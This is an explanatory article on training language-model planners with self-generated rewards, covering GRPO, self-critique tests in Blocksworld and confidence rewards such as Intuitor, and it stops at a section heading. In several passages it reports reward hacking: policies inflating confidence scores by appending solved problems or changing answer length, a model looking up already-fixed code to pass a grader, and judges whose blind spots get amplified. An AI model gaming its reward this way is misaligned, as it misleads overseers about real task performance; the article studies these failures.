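# Intrinsic reinforcement learning for language-model planners

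## How a planner is trained, and what it means for it to reward itself

Intrinsic reinforcement learning trains a language model using rewards that come from the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score usually comes from people, a list of correct answers, or a program that tracks the attempt's results. Intrinsic methods instead use the model's confidence in what it wrote, the agreement among several of its answers, or its own assessment of its work. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses mathematics problems and fairly small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). There is less evidence on plans made of actions.

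Here, a planner is a language model that produces a sequence of steps towards a goal. The steps may be lines of reasoning, a list of actions, or moves in an environment that responds to each one. Suppose a van is at a depot and the goal is to get a parcel from a warehouse to a shop. One correct plan is to drive to the warehouse, load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload it. The model writes this plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, which in this example is a whole plan. Sampling is random, so the same prompt yields different rollouts, some of which leave out loading the parcel. The reward is the number that training assigns to a rollout.

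### Where the reward usually comes from

The older source of reward is human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model then scores far more rollouts than people could read. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, object that the annotation is expensive and can carry bias. A reward model also only approximates human judgement, and a policy under heavy training tends to find outputs that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, and it raises the reward without improving performance on the task. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Its developers' reason, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*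 (2026), was that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, DeepSeek added reward models back in the last training stage of the successor, DeepSeek-R1, to score helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned instead from automatic checks of whether its final answer matched the answer key or its code ran correctly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It removes the reward model, but people still have to supply expert solutions for mathematics and thorough test suites for code. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models match or surpass the experts who would supply them.

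For planners that act, the reward comes from an environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an environment as a set of possible actions and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds a prompt and a grader. For the van, the environment would be a small simulator that tracks where the van and the parcel are, and the grader would check whether the parcel ended up in the shop. Realistic environments cost much more. Interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Even then, a model may be able to hack the grader. For example, a model asked to fix a bug can sometimes look up a later version of the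 code in which a programmer has already fixed it.

These costs are the practical case for intrinsic rewards, which need no raters, no key and no simulator.

### From scores to an update

Most of the experiments use one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and change only the score that goes into it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), another DeepSeek paper, introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that takes less compute. Both algorithms measure each reward against a baseline for its prompt, since a mediocre plan for a hard problem may deserve more encouragement than a decent plan for an easy one. PPO trains an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt.

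1. The policy writes a group of rollouts for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Zhao and colleagues used 7.
2. A reward function gives each rollout a score r.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from r and divides by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / std. The result, A, is the rollout's advantage. Every token in the rollout takes the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in a successful plan gains as much as the step that made it succeed.
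4. For each token, the algorithm takes the ratio of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced the rollout, and multiplies the ratio by A. Adjusting the weights to raise the total makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.
5. A clipping rule limits the step. If the limit ε is 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good token's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad token's ratio below 0.8.

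The objective also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the objective subtracts the divergence between the policy and the reference, multiplied by a coefficient β. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. If the two probabilities are equal, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. When developers use PPO for RLHF, they subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

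Researchers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.005 for their main runs. Some recent methods, such as the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave the penalty out. The penalty depends only on distance from the old model, not on whether a plan works, so it slows the learning of good and bad habits alike.

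The next example uses four rollouts for the van problem. Their confidence scores are invented, and a higher score means the model generated the plan with less uncertainty.

| Rollout | Plan | Correctness reward | Advantage | Confidence score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive to warehouse, load, drive to shop, unload | 1 | +1 | 2.1 | +1.26 |
| 2 | Load, drive to shop, unload | 0 | −1 | 1.9 | +0.63 |
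| 3 | Drive to warehouse, drive to shop, unload | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.63 |
| 4 | Drive to warehouse, load, return to depot, drive to shop, unload | 1 | +1 | 1.3 | −1.26 |

In rollout 2, the planner tries to load a parcel that is somewhere else, and in rollout 3 it never loads the parcel. Rollout 4 makes a detour but delivers it. The correctness rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives advantages of plus or minus 1. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one fewer would shrink all the advantages in the table without changing their signs.) The confidence scores have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. When they replace the correctness rewards, the algorithm discourages the correct but low-confidence fourth plan more strongly than any other, and it encourages the second plan, which fails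 at its first step. It still correctly encourages rollout 1 and discourages rollout 3. Over many prompts, the effect of training therefore depends on how often the confident plans are also correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 1.74, 1.72, 1.68 and 1.66 would produce exactly the same advantages as those in the table, so a barely detectable preference changes the policy as much as a strong one. Barber and Denain also note that GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. Correctness rewards produce such ties whenever all the plans fail, but confidence scores are continuous and rarely tie. A planner with a confidence reward therefore keeps shifting toward the plans it slightly prefers, even on problems it cannot solve.

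### Three kinds of intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward is a training score computed only from the model's own probabilities, samples or judgements. An external reward uses information from another source, such as a person, an answer key, a program or an environment. In the van example, a reward is intrinsic if one can compute it from the prompt and the model alone, without learning where the parcel ended up.

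The first kind rewards confidence, which researchers often measure through entropy, or how spread out a probability distribution is. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formula, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. If the model gives "load" and "drive" a probability of one half each, H is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to about 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 to about 0.06. Averaging H over the tokens of a rollout and reversing the sign gives a reward that rises as the model becomes more confident. Self-certainty, the score that Zhao and colleagues use, measures how far the distribution is from one in which every token is equally likely. Neither measure depends on which token has the high probability, so a planner that puts 0.99 on "load" while the van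 is still at the depot has low entropy even though its plan is useless.

The second kind of reward is based on agreement. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a rollout earns a reward if its final answer is the most common one. For the third kind, the model grades or compares its own outputs, and the result is the reward.

In each case the reward stands in for correctness, and a policy can learn to exploit it. In one run by Zhao and colleagues, a fixed copy of the starting model supplied the confidence scores. Around the hundredth update, the policy began appending a second, already solved problem to its answers. The scores rose, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

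The literature has no settled name for these methods. Zhao and colleagues call them reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, use the same name and point out that it describes a set of replacement rewards for existing algorithms, not a new algorithm. He and colleagues prefer unsupervised RLVR. Their term also includes some rewards from outside the model, such as those for correctly predicting the next words of an unlabelled text, which can be checked against the text itself. But it excludes general self-judgement, because He and colleagues restrict themselves to tasks with verifiable answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) classifies confidence and consensus rewards as "intrinsic motivation", a phrase with a longer history and a rather different meaning.

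### Curiosity, and rewards from another model

In that older sense, an intrinsic reward gives an agent a reason to explore. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained in the video games VizDoom and Super Mario Bros. and rewarded for reaching situations whose outcome they had failed to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports training agents on such rewards alone in 54 environments, with surprisingly good results in many games, though the method had trouble where events were random. There are other older kinds of intrinsic reward besides novelty. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology, in which some rewards depend on an agent's knowledge of its surroundings, including rewards for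 getting better at prediction, and others depend on its competence.

Prabhudesai and colleagues remark that exploration methods mostly maximize entropy, whereas their method for language models minimizes it. A curiosity reward is higher when the agent's predictions about the world are wrong, while their reward is higher when the planner is more confident. Unlike the confidence score, the curiosity reward depends on the environment at every step, because it compares a prediction with what happened next. By the definition above, it is therefore partly external, even though nobody designed it for the task.

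*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) falls somewhere between the two traditions. It trains an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack, which displays short messages about events, such as the killing of a monster. The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which it preferred. They trained a reward model on the preferences and used it to train the agent, a separate and much smaller network. An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to collect a set of recorded games beforehand by having the language model label messages while the agent was playing.

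Both groups call the reward intrinsic, and it is in the sense that it does not come from the game. But it comes from Llama 2, which does not play the game and is not changed by the agent's training. If the agent picks up a bad habit, Llama 2 still scores that habit as it did before. When a planner rewards itself, the same weights usually produce both the plan and the score, so every update changes both.

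### What people still supply

Training is "fully unsupervised" in the sense that no one labels the rollouts, but it still depends on human work, beginning with the pretraining text. The model learned from that text the probabilities that later serve as its confidence. If people rarely wrote down correct plans of some kind, the model is unlikely to be confident in them.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, is another contribution. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran their main experiments on instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues compared such models with base models, which have had only pretraining, and found that RLIF improved the base models early in training but did little for the instruction-tuned ones. They attribute most of the early gain to better instruction-following, with only a small gain in reasoning. If they are right, part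 of what looks like self-improvement is the base model learning to follow instructions, which the other models had already learned from people.

Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both took their prompts from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The confidence reward ignores the collection's answers, but people wrote the problems and made sure that they have answers. Agreement rewards also require a program to extract the final answers and decide which of them match. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for extracting and matching answers. In the van problem, for example, two plans can differ in every line and both deliver the parcel, but a vote over their wording would count them as disagreeing.

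Finally, someone has to decide when to stop training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the accuracy of most base models rose for roughly the first 20 updates, then declined and ended below its starting level. The intrinsic reward doesn't reveal this decline because it measures confidence, which keeps growing. An experimenter can find the best stopping point by testing successive versions of the model on problems with known answers, but that requires an answer key, though a much smaller one than RLVR needs.

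## Whether a model can judge its own plans: the Blocksworld experiments

A planner that grades its own plans can learn from the grades only if they separate good plans from bad ones. Researchers can test this before any training by having a model judge a set of plans and comparing its answers with those of a program that applies the rules exactly. Most of these tests use Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table.

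### What makes a plan valid

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, γ is a transition function, s₀ is the starting state and G is a set of goal states. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined if the action is impossible there. An action's preconditions are the conditions that make it possible. A plan is executable if each action is possible in the state that the earlier actions produced, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

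Blocksworld has four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing sits on it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
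| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A valid plan is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A and stack A on B. Without the second action, the plan still reads well, and A is clear when the hand reaches for it. But the hand is still holding C, so picking up A breaks the precondition that the hand be empty. A plan can also meet every precondition and still miss the goal. For example, unstacking C and putting it down is possible, but it leaves A on the table.

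Researchers usually write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). VAL, a plan checker from 2004, reads the PDDL files, checks the plan action by action, and reports the first action whose preconditions fail or the goals that remain unmet. It is sound, meaning it never approves an invalid plan.

Many researchers expected models to be better at judging plans than at writing them, because checking a plan takes one pass through it, while writing one may require searching through a great many sequences of actions.

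### GPT-4 as its own judge

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) doubted that the argument applies to language models. They reasoned that if a model answers by something like approximate retrieval from its training text, the number of steps a task takes in theory should make little difference to its performance.

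The experiment used 100 random Blocksworld problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4 both wrote and judged the plans. It wrote each plan from a prompt containing the rules in English and one solved example. In a separate query, it received the rules, the problem and the plan, and judged whether the plan was valid. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, its criticism went into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop stopped when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds.

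| Method | Correct plans out of 100 | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 judging its own plans | 55 | 3.48 |
| VAL judging GPT-4's plans | 88 | 4.18 |

Self-critique did help, though Valmeekam and colleagues note that some of the gain may come from having several attempts. They trace the gap between 55 and 88 to false approvals. GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 correct final plans but also 38 of the 45 wrong ones, so 41% of the plans it approved didn't work.

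The rate of 38 in 45 exaggerates how lenient GPT-4 was. Whenever it caught a wrong plan, the loop replaced that plan with another, so the wrong plans left at the end were mostly those it had missed. A training reward has no such loop, since it scores every rollout. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a better guide, a test in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans drawn from its own output, outside the loop. It approved 53 of the 55 correct plans and 17 of the 45 wrong ones, which is still more than a third of the wrong plans.

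The same follow-up study compared GPT-4's explanations with VAL's. Of those 45 wrong plans, 40 contained an impossible action. GPT-4 rejected 25 of the 40 but never correctly identified the first impossible action and the precondition that failed. A reward based only on the verdict would count these rejections as successes, although the reasoning behind them was wrong.

Stechly and colleagues also removed the criticism. They gave GPT-4 the same prompt repeatedly and used VAL to pick out a correct plan if there was one. This solved 68% of the problems with up to 15 attempts and 72% with 25. Choosing the most common of 15 plans solved 42%, compared with 40% for a single attempt. So GPT-4 often produced a correct plan in one of its samples, but neither its own judgement nor a vote could reliably identify it.

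### A prompt that makes the model track the state

In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported much better results from the same basic loop. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, and allowed up to ten rounds of criticism. In the main experiments the planning prompt contained 16 solved problems. The critique prompt contained the full PDDL rules and told the model to do three things for every action in the plan:

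1. Find the action's preconditions in the rules.
2. Check whether the current state meets them.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The model then had to conclude that the plan was correct, was wrong, or didn't reach the goal. In the three-block example, the model would have to write after the first action that the hand holds C. When it reached "pick up A", which needs an empty hand, it would already have written the conflicting fact.

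The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. Logistics problems involve moving packages between cities by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot needs keys to get from room to room.

| Problems | First plan | With self-critique | With VAL's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
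| Logistics, harder set | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder set | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |

Other models also improved on Blocksworld with 3 to 5 blocks, GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Self-critique raised scores on nine further domains too, but these had only 21 problems each, and some of the starting scores were oddly low. In a very easy domain called Movie, Gemini went from 3.8% to 100%. An earlier study had already reached 100% there with simple step-by-step prompting, so part of Gemini's gain probably has little to do with judgement.

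The most common error was still to approve a wrong plan, and false rejections were very rare. Asking for several verdicts raised the share of correct plans on 1,000 validation problems from 79.7% with a single verdict to 84.6% with a majority of five. Two verdicts did about as well, at 84.5%. Because a tie counted as a rejection, both had to be approvals, which made the judge stricter.

Gemini's main obstacle on the harder sets was repairing its plans rather than judging them. Even with VAL's feedback on what was wrong, it solved fewer than two in five of the harder Logistics problems. All of these problems are small by the standards of classical planning programs.

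### The prompt, the model, or both

Bohnet and colleagues tested their critique prompt with parts removed, which shows how much of the gain came from the wording. With the full prompt and no worked examples of criticism, Gemini's score on the validation problems rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. Removing the PDDL rules lowered the final score to 74.4%, and also removing the three-part instruction lowered it to 64.0%. The barest version, which asked only for a chain-of-thought check of the plan, raised the score from 56.1% to 57.5%, well within the margin of error. It used about 3.4 model calls per problem, compared with 6.1 for the full prompt. Since the loop ends when the judge approves a plan, the bare prompt evidently led to quicker approvals.

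They also ran the older study's prompts on Gemini. In English, with one solved example, self-critique raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 had gained 15 points with similar prompts in 2023, so a newer model can't be the whole explanation. The notation also mattered. With the problems in PDDL, the step-by-step version raised Gemini's accuracy from 39.2% to 65.0%.

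The model matters too. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, got no benefit from self-critique in Blocksworld and only a modest one in Logistics. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to criticize plans step by step, it approved fewer wrong plans (7.6% instead of 18.6% in a mixed test set) but rejected more correct ones, and the full loop solved 53% of the problems instead of 55%. The evidence suggests that both the model and the prompt contribute, and that the prompt contributes more. It doesn't include a test of the 2025 prompt on the 2023 GPT-4, which would separate the two effects.

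### Disguised names and the 2026 tests

Blocksworld appears in many textbooks and papers, so a model may be relying on familiar wording. In Mystery Blocksworld the rules stay the same but the words change. "Unstack" may become "feast", and a clear block may be described as having "province". This doesn't affect a program like VAL, which only checks plans against the rules.

Stechly and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 4% of these problems in one attempt and none with self-critique. As a judge, it made the opposite error here and rejected nearly every plan, including 97 of 100 correct ones. Gemini did better in the later study, on a variant of the disguised problems and with 16 solved examples to learn from. It solved only 35.2% using its own judgement, but that was almost as many as with VAL's feedback. Its checking was still fragile. In one transcript that Bohnet and colleagues print,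 Gemini correctly found the fault in the tenth step of a plan, then submitted the same plan again. The second time, it rejected the plan for an impossible first action that did not appear anywhere in it.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested how names affect a model's planning. They renamed a growing share of the Blocksworld predicates (the words for facts such as "clear") while keeping the structure and the best solutions the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never declined to answer, so the additional invalid plans came without warning. The study did not test self-critique, but a judge that relies on the same familiar words would probably be least reliable on the problems where the planner does worst.

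The tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, from October 2026, did include a judge. They gave four older models 50 tasks in five domains, with rules in ordinary prose and random strings as object names. In one set-up the models acted one step at a time, and an impossible action ended the attempt. The judge was a second call to the same model, which reviewed each action before it was carried out. None of the four models improved. GPT-4o solved 40% of the solvable tasks without the judge and 35% with it, a difference well within chance for 40 tasks. Impossible actions ended 67% of attempts without the judge and 66% with it. The judge rejected some proposals, but each rejection used part of a limited budget, and the share of attempts that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%.

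Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models recognized this in 5 of 40 attempts without the reviewer and in none with it. A judge that can't detect when a goal is unreachable will keep rewarding whichever failed plan looks most plausible.

The reviewer had to work out the current state from the history of actions. That may be why it did worse than Gemini had with its written-out states, although the tasks and models also differ. None of the self-critique results so far comes from a model trained to reason at length. Such models do part of this checking unprompted, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that they may behave differently. They cite earlier work that found reasoning models much better at planning but still unreliable on larger and disguised problems. Reasoning models may also rely on familiarity with the problem. When one summarized its own work, it listed the whole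 tower above a block, which *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) attributes to prior knowledge of Blocksworld.

### The case for an outside checker, and the reply

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of both GPT-4 studies, concludes in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models are very good at proposing candidate plans, but that these plans carry no guarantee of correctness, and asking the same model to check them doesn't provide one. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) builds a design on this conclusion, in which the model suggests plans and helps people write down the rules, while outside critics decide which plans pass. The same kind of checker can provide a training reward, and *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses such a reward to train a model to plan with reinforcement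 learning.

A checker can be easy to build when the rules are simple. *SAGE* (2026) describes one for household tasks in a simulator, with about 250 lines of handwritten rules and no language model. But someone has to write those rules correctly, and language models often get them wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of PDDL descriptions by language models had the right meaning, although most had the right syntax. Kambhampati concedes that it isn't feasible to write a sound checker for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. He adds that without such a checker to expose its errors, a language model is easier to mistake for a competent critic.

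Bohnet and colleagues reply that perfect checkers are unavailable for most planning tasks people care about, such as planning holidays or scheduling meetings, and that self-critique with a good prompt comes close to VAL's results. Their results support the second claim for small, formal problems but give less support to the first, because the judge did best when given a complete set of PDDL rules, and anyone who has those rules can also run VAL. The gain was much smaller when the problems were in English. None of these studies tested the judge on holiday plans, where it would be most useful and its mistakes would be hardest to count.

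### What a flawed judge does as a reward

If a share p of all plans is correct, and a judge approves a share t of the correct plans and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of approved plans that are correct is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). In a made-up example, 40 of 100 plans are correct, and the judge approves 95% of the correct plans and 60% of the wrong ones. It therefore approves 38 correct plans and 36 wrong ones. Only 51% of the rewarded plans are correct, even though the judge approves nearly all the correct ones.

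Such a reward can still provide a useful training signal. With a score of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, GRPO gives an approved plan an advantage of about +0.59 and a rejected one about −1.69. Averaged over the judge's errors, correct plans get +0.48 and wrong plans −0.32, so the first update favours correct plans. A judge that rejects nearly everything would provide much less signal. In the mixed test set for Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 approved 5 plans out of 500. At that rate, all eight rollouts in a group would score 0 about 92% of the time, and a group with identical scores gives GRPO no training signal.

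After the first update, the results depend on whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose, for simplicity, that the judge stays fixed and that after each round of training the planner produces only the plans the judge approved, in the same proportions. In the random case, the judge has a 60% chance of approving any wrong plan each time. In the systematic case, 36 of the 60 wrong plans share a fault that the judge can't detect, so it always approves them, and it always rejects the other 24. The percentages of correct plans below follow from these invented numbers.

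| Rounds | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 87% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 28% |

After one round, the two cases look identical. In later rounds, the random mistakes disappear, while the systematic ones come to dominate because the judge occasionally rejects a correct plan but never rejects one with the hidden fault. Approval rises in both columns, so training would look successful in either case to someone tracking only the reward.

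Real judges probably make both kinds of mistake. Gemini's gain from multiple verdicts suggests that some of its false approvals varied from one sample to the next. A developer can reduce those by asking again, or by training the judge itself, as researchers have tried with self-verification in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. More votes won't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, such as overlooking that the hand is still full, and training on the model's approval would make plans with that flaw more common.

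## Rewarding confidence: Intuitor and entropy minimization

A program can also compute a planner's confidence in its own work from the probabilities the model assigns when generating each token. This takes no critique prompt or second query, and the score is finer than approval or rejection. But a model can be highly confident in a plan whose fault it can't detect, so systematic mistakes remain a problem. The experiments in this section test chains of reasoning on mathematics, science and programming problems, not plans made of actions.

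### Measuring confidence

Zhao and colleagues named their method Intuitor. Its reward is self-certainty, the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the rollout, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. If all tokens are equally likely, V pᵢⱼ is always 1 and the score is zero. The score rises as the distribution becomes less even.

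Entropy also measures unevenness, but it weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight. The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the model gives them these probabilities at one point in a plan:

| Distribution | load | drive | unload | return | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
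| A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |

For A, multiplying the probabilities by 4 gives 3.4 once and 0.2 three times. The logarithms are 1.22 and −1.61, their average over the four tokens is −0.90, and reversing the sign gives 0.90. For B, the products are 1.96 twice and 0.04 twice, and the same steps give 1.27.

Self-certainty is higher for B, even though B splits its probability between "load" and "drive", because B gives the other two tokens almost no probability. A reward for low entropy favours A, where one token is clearly the most likely. Which distribution is better depends on the plan. If the van has two parcels to collect and the order doesn't matter, an even split between two first moves is harmless, and an entropy reward would needlessly push the planner towards one of them. If the van is still at the depot and only "drive"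 works, the even split is a defect, but it barely affects self-certainty. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, so self-certainty depends largely on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of all the tokens that make no sense in that position.

A third measure is the probability of the whole sequence. It adds up the log probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and ignores the alternatives. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it alongside a token-entropy reward in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They expected sequence probability to suit short problems with a few good solutions, and token entropy to suit long chains of reasoning, where uncertainty at every step can lead to errors.

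Sequence probability favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of 10 tokens scores −1.05 and a plan of 100 tokens scores −10.5. When Zhao and colleagues used this reward on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the answers shrank and accuracy fell sharply. Dividing the score by the number of tokens favours long answers instead. Adding 90 easy tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, to the ten-token plan raises its average from −0.105 to −0.020. With this averaged reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write overlong answers, and training became unstable.

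Length also distorts a newer measure, which Wen, Yu and colleagues published in May 2026 in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*. It measures how strongly the model's weights would change if the model trained to reproduce a given rollout. A small change suggests that the model already fits the rollout well, so the rollout earns a high reward. The raw figure fell from about 180 for answers of 250 tokens to about 90 for answers of 1,000, whatever their quality. Multiplying by the square root of the length made the figures nearly equal. Without this correction, the answers grew longer and accuracy collapsed. The method then ranks the rollouts in each group and assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 69.8% over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for Intuitor and 67.1% for GRPO with an answer key. On the 3B model, it tied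 with GRPO at about 59%, two points ahead of Intuitor.

### Intuitor against an answer key

Intuitor changes only the scoring step of GRPO, computing each rollout's score from the policy's own probabilities. Each update uses 128 of the 7,500 MATH training problems, and the policy generates 7 rollouts per problem, or 896 in total. The updated policy then generates and scores the next batch. Fifty-eight updates cover the training set about once.

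Zhao and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO, which used the answer key but had the same settings otherwise. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH500 contains 500 competition math problems. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs, and CRUXEval tests whether it can predict what a short Python function will return. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-3B got right.

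| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO with answer key | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.673 | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| MATH500 | 0.544 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.153 |
| CRUXEval | 0.236 | 0.341 | 0.416 |

Intuitor achieved about three quarters of the mathematics gain from training with the answer key, without using any answers. After ten updates it reached 0.811 on GSM8K and 0.618 on MATH500, slightly above its final scores, so the other 48 updates brought no further improvement in mathematics.

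The programming results are more surprising, since neither model had trained on code in these runs. Zhao and colleagues argue that self-certainty rewards the whole line of reasoning, not only its end as an answer key does, and they observed that Intuitor's model often reasoned in words before it wrote code. Their printed examples suggest that part of the gap may simply come from whether the model attempts the problem. The answer-key model responded to one problem by returning the placeholder from the prompt, a comment that marks where the code should go, and it refused another problem. On a third problem, the Intuitor model also returned the placeholder after 20 updates, but it wrote a correct program by update 40.

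The programming gap also varies a great deal with the set-up. When Zhao's group removed the KL penalty, Intuitor's LiveCodeBench score was 0.081, no better than that of the answer-key model, while its mathematics scores barely changed. Wen and colleagues reran both methods on the 3B model and got 14.9% for Intuitor and 12.3% for answer-key training. On the 7B model they got 19.8% and 7.4%, whereas Zhao's group had found 19.0% and 20.0%. Intuitor was ahead on CRUXEval in all of these comparisons, so its advantage there looks more dependable. In the rerun, the 3B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 36.9% to 24.5% after Intuitor training, a drop that Zhao's group had not recorded.

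Confidence may be most useful as a reward before training with an answer key. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the two kinds of advantage, the 3B model did slightly worse than with the key alone. One pass through the problems with Intuitor followed by one with the key gave a score of 0.672 on MATH500, compared with 0.644 for two passes with the key.

### A frozen scorer and a moving one

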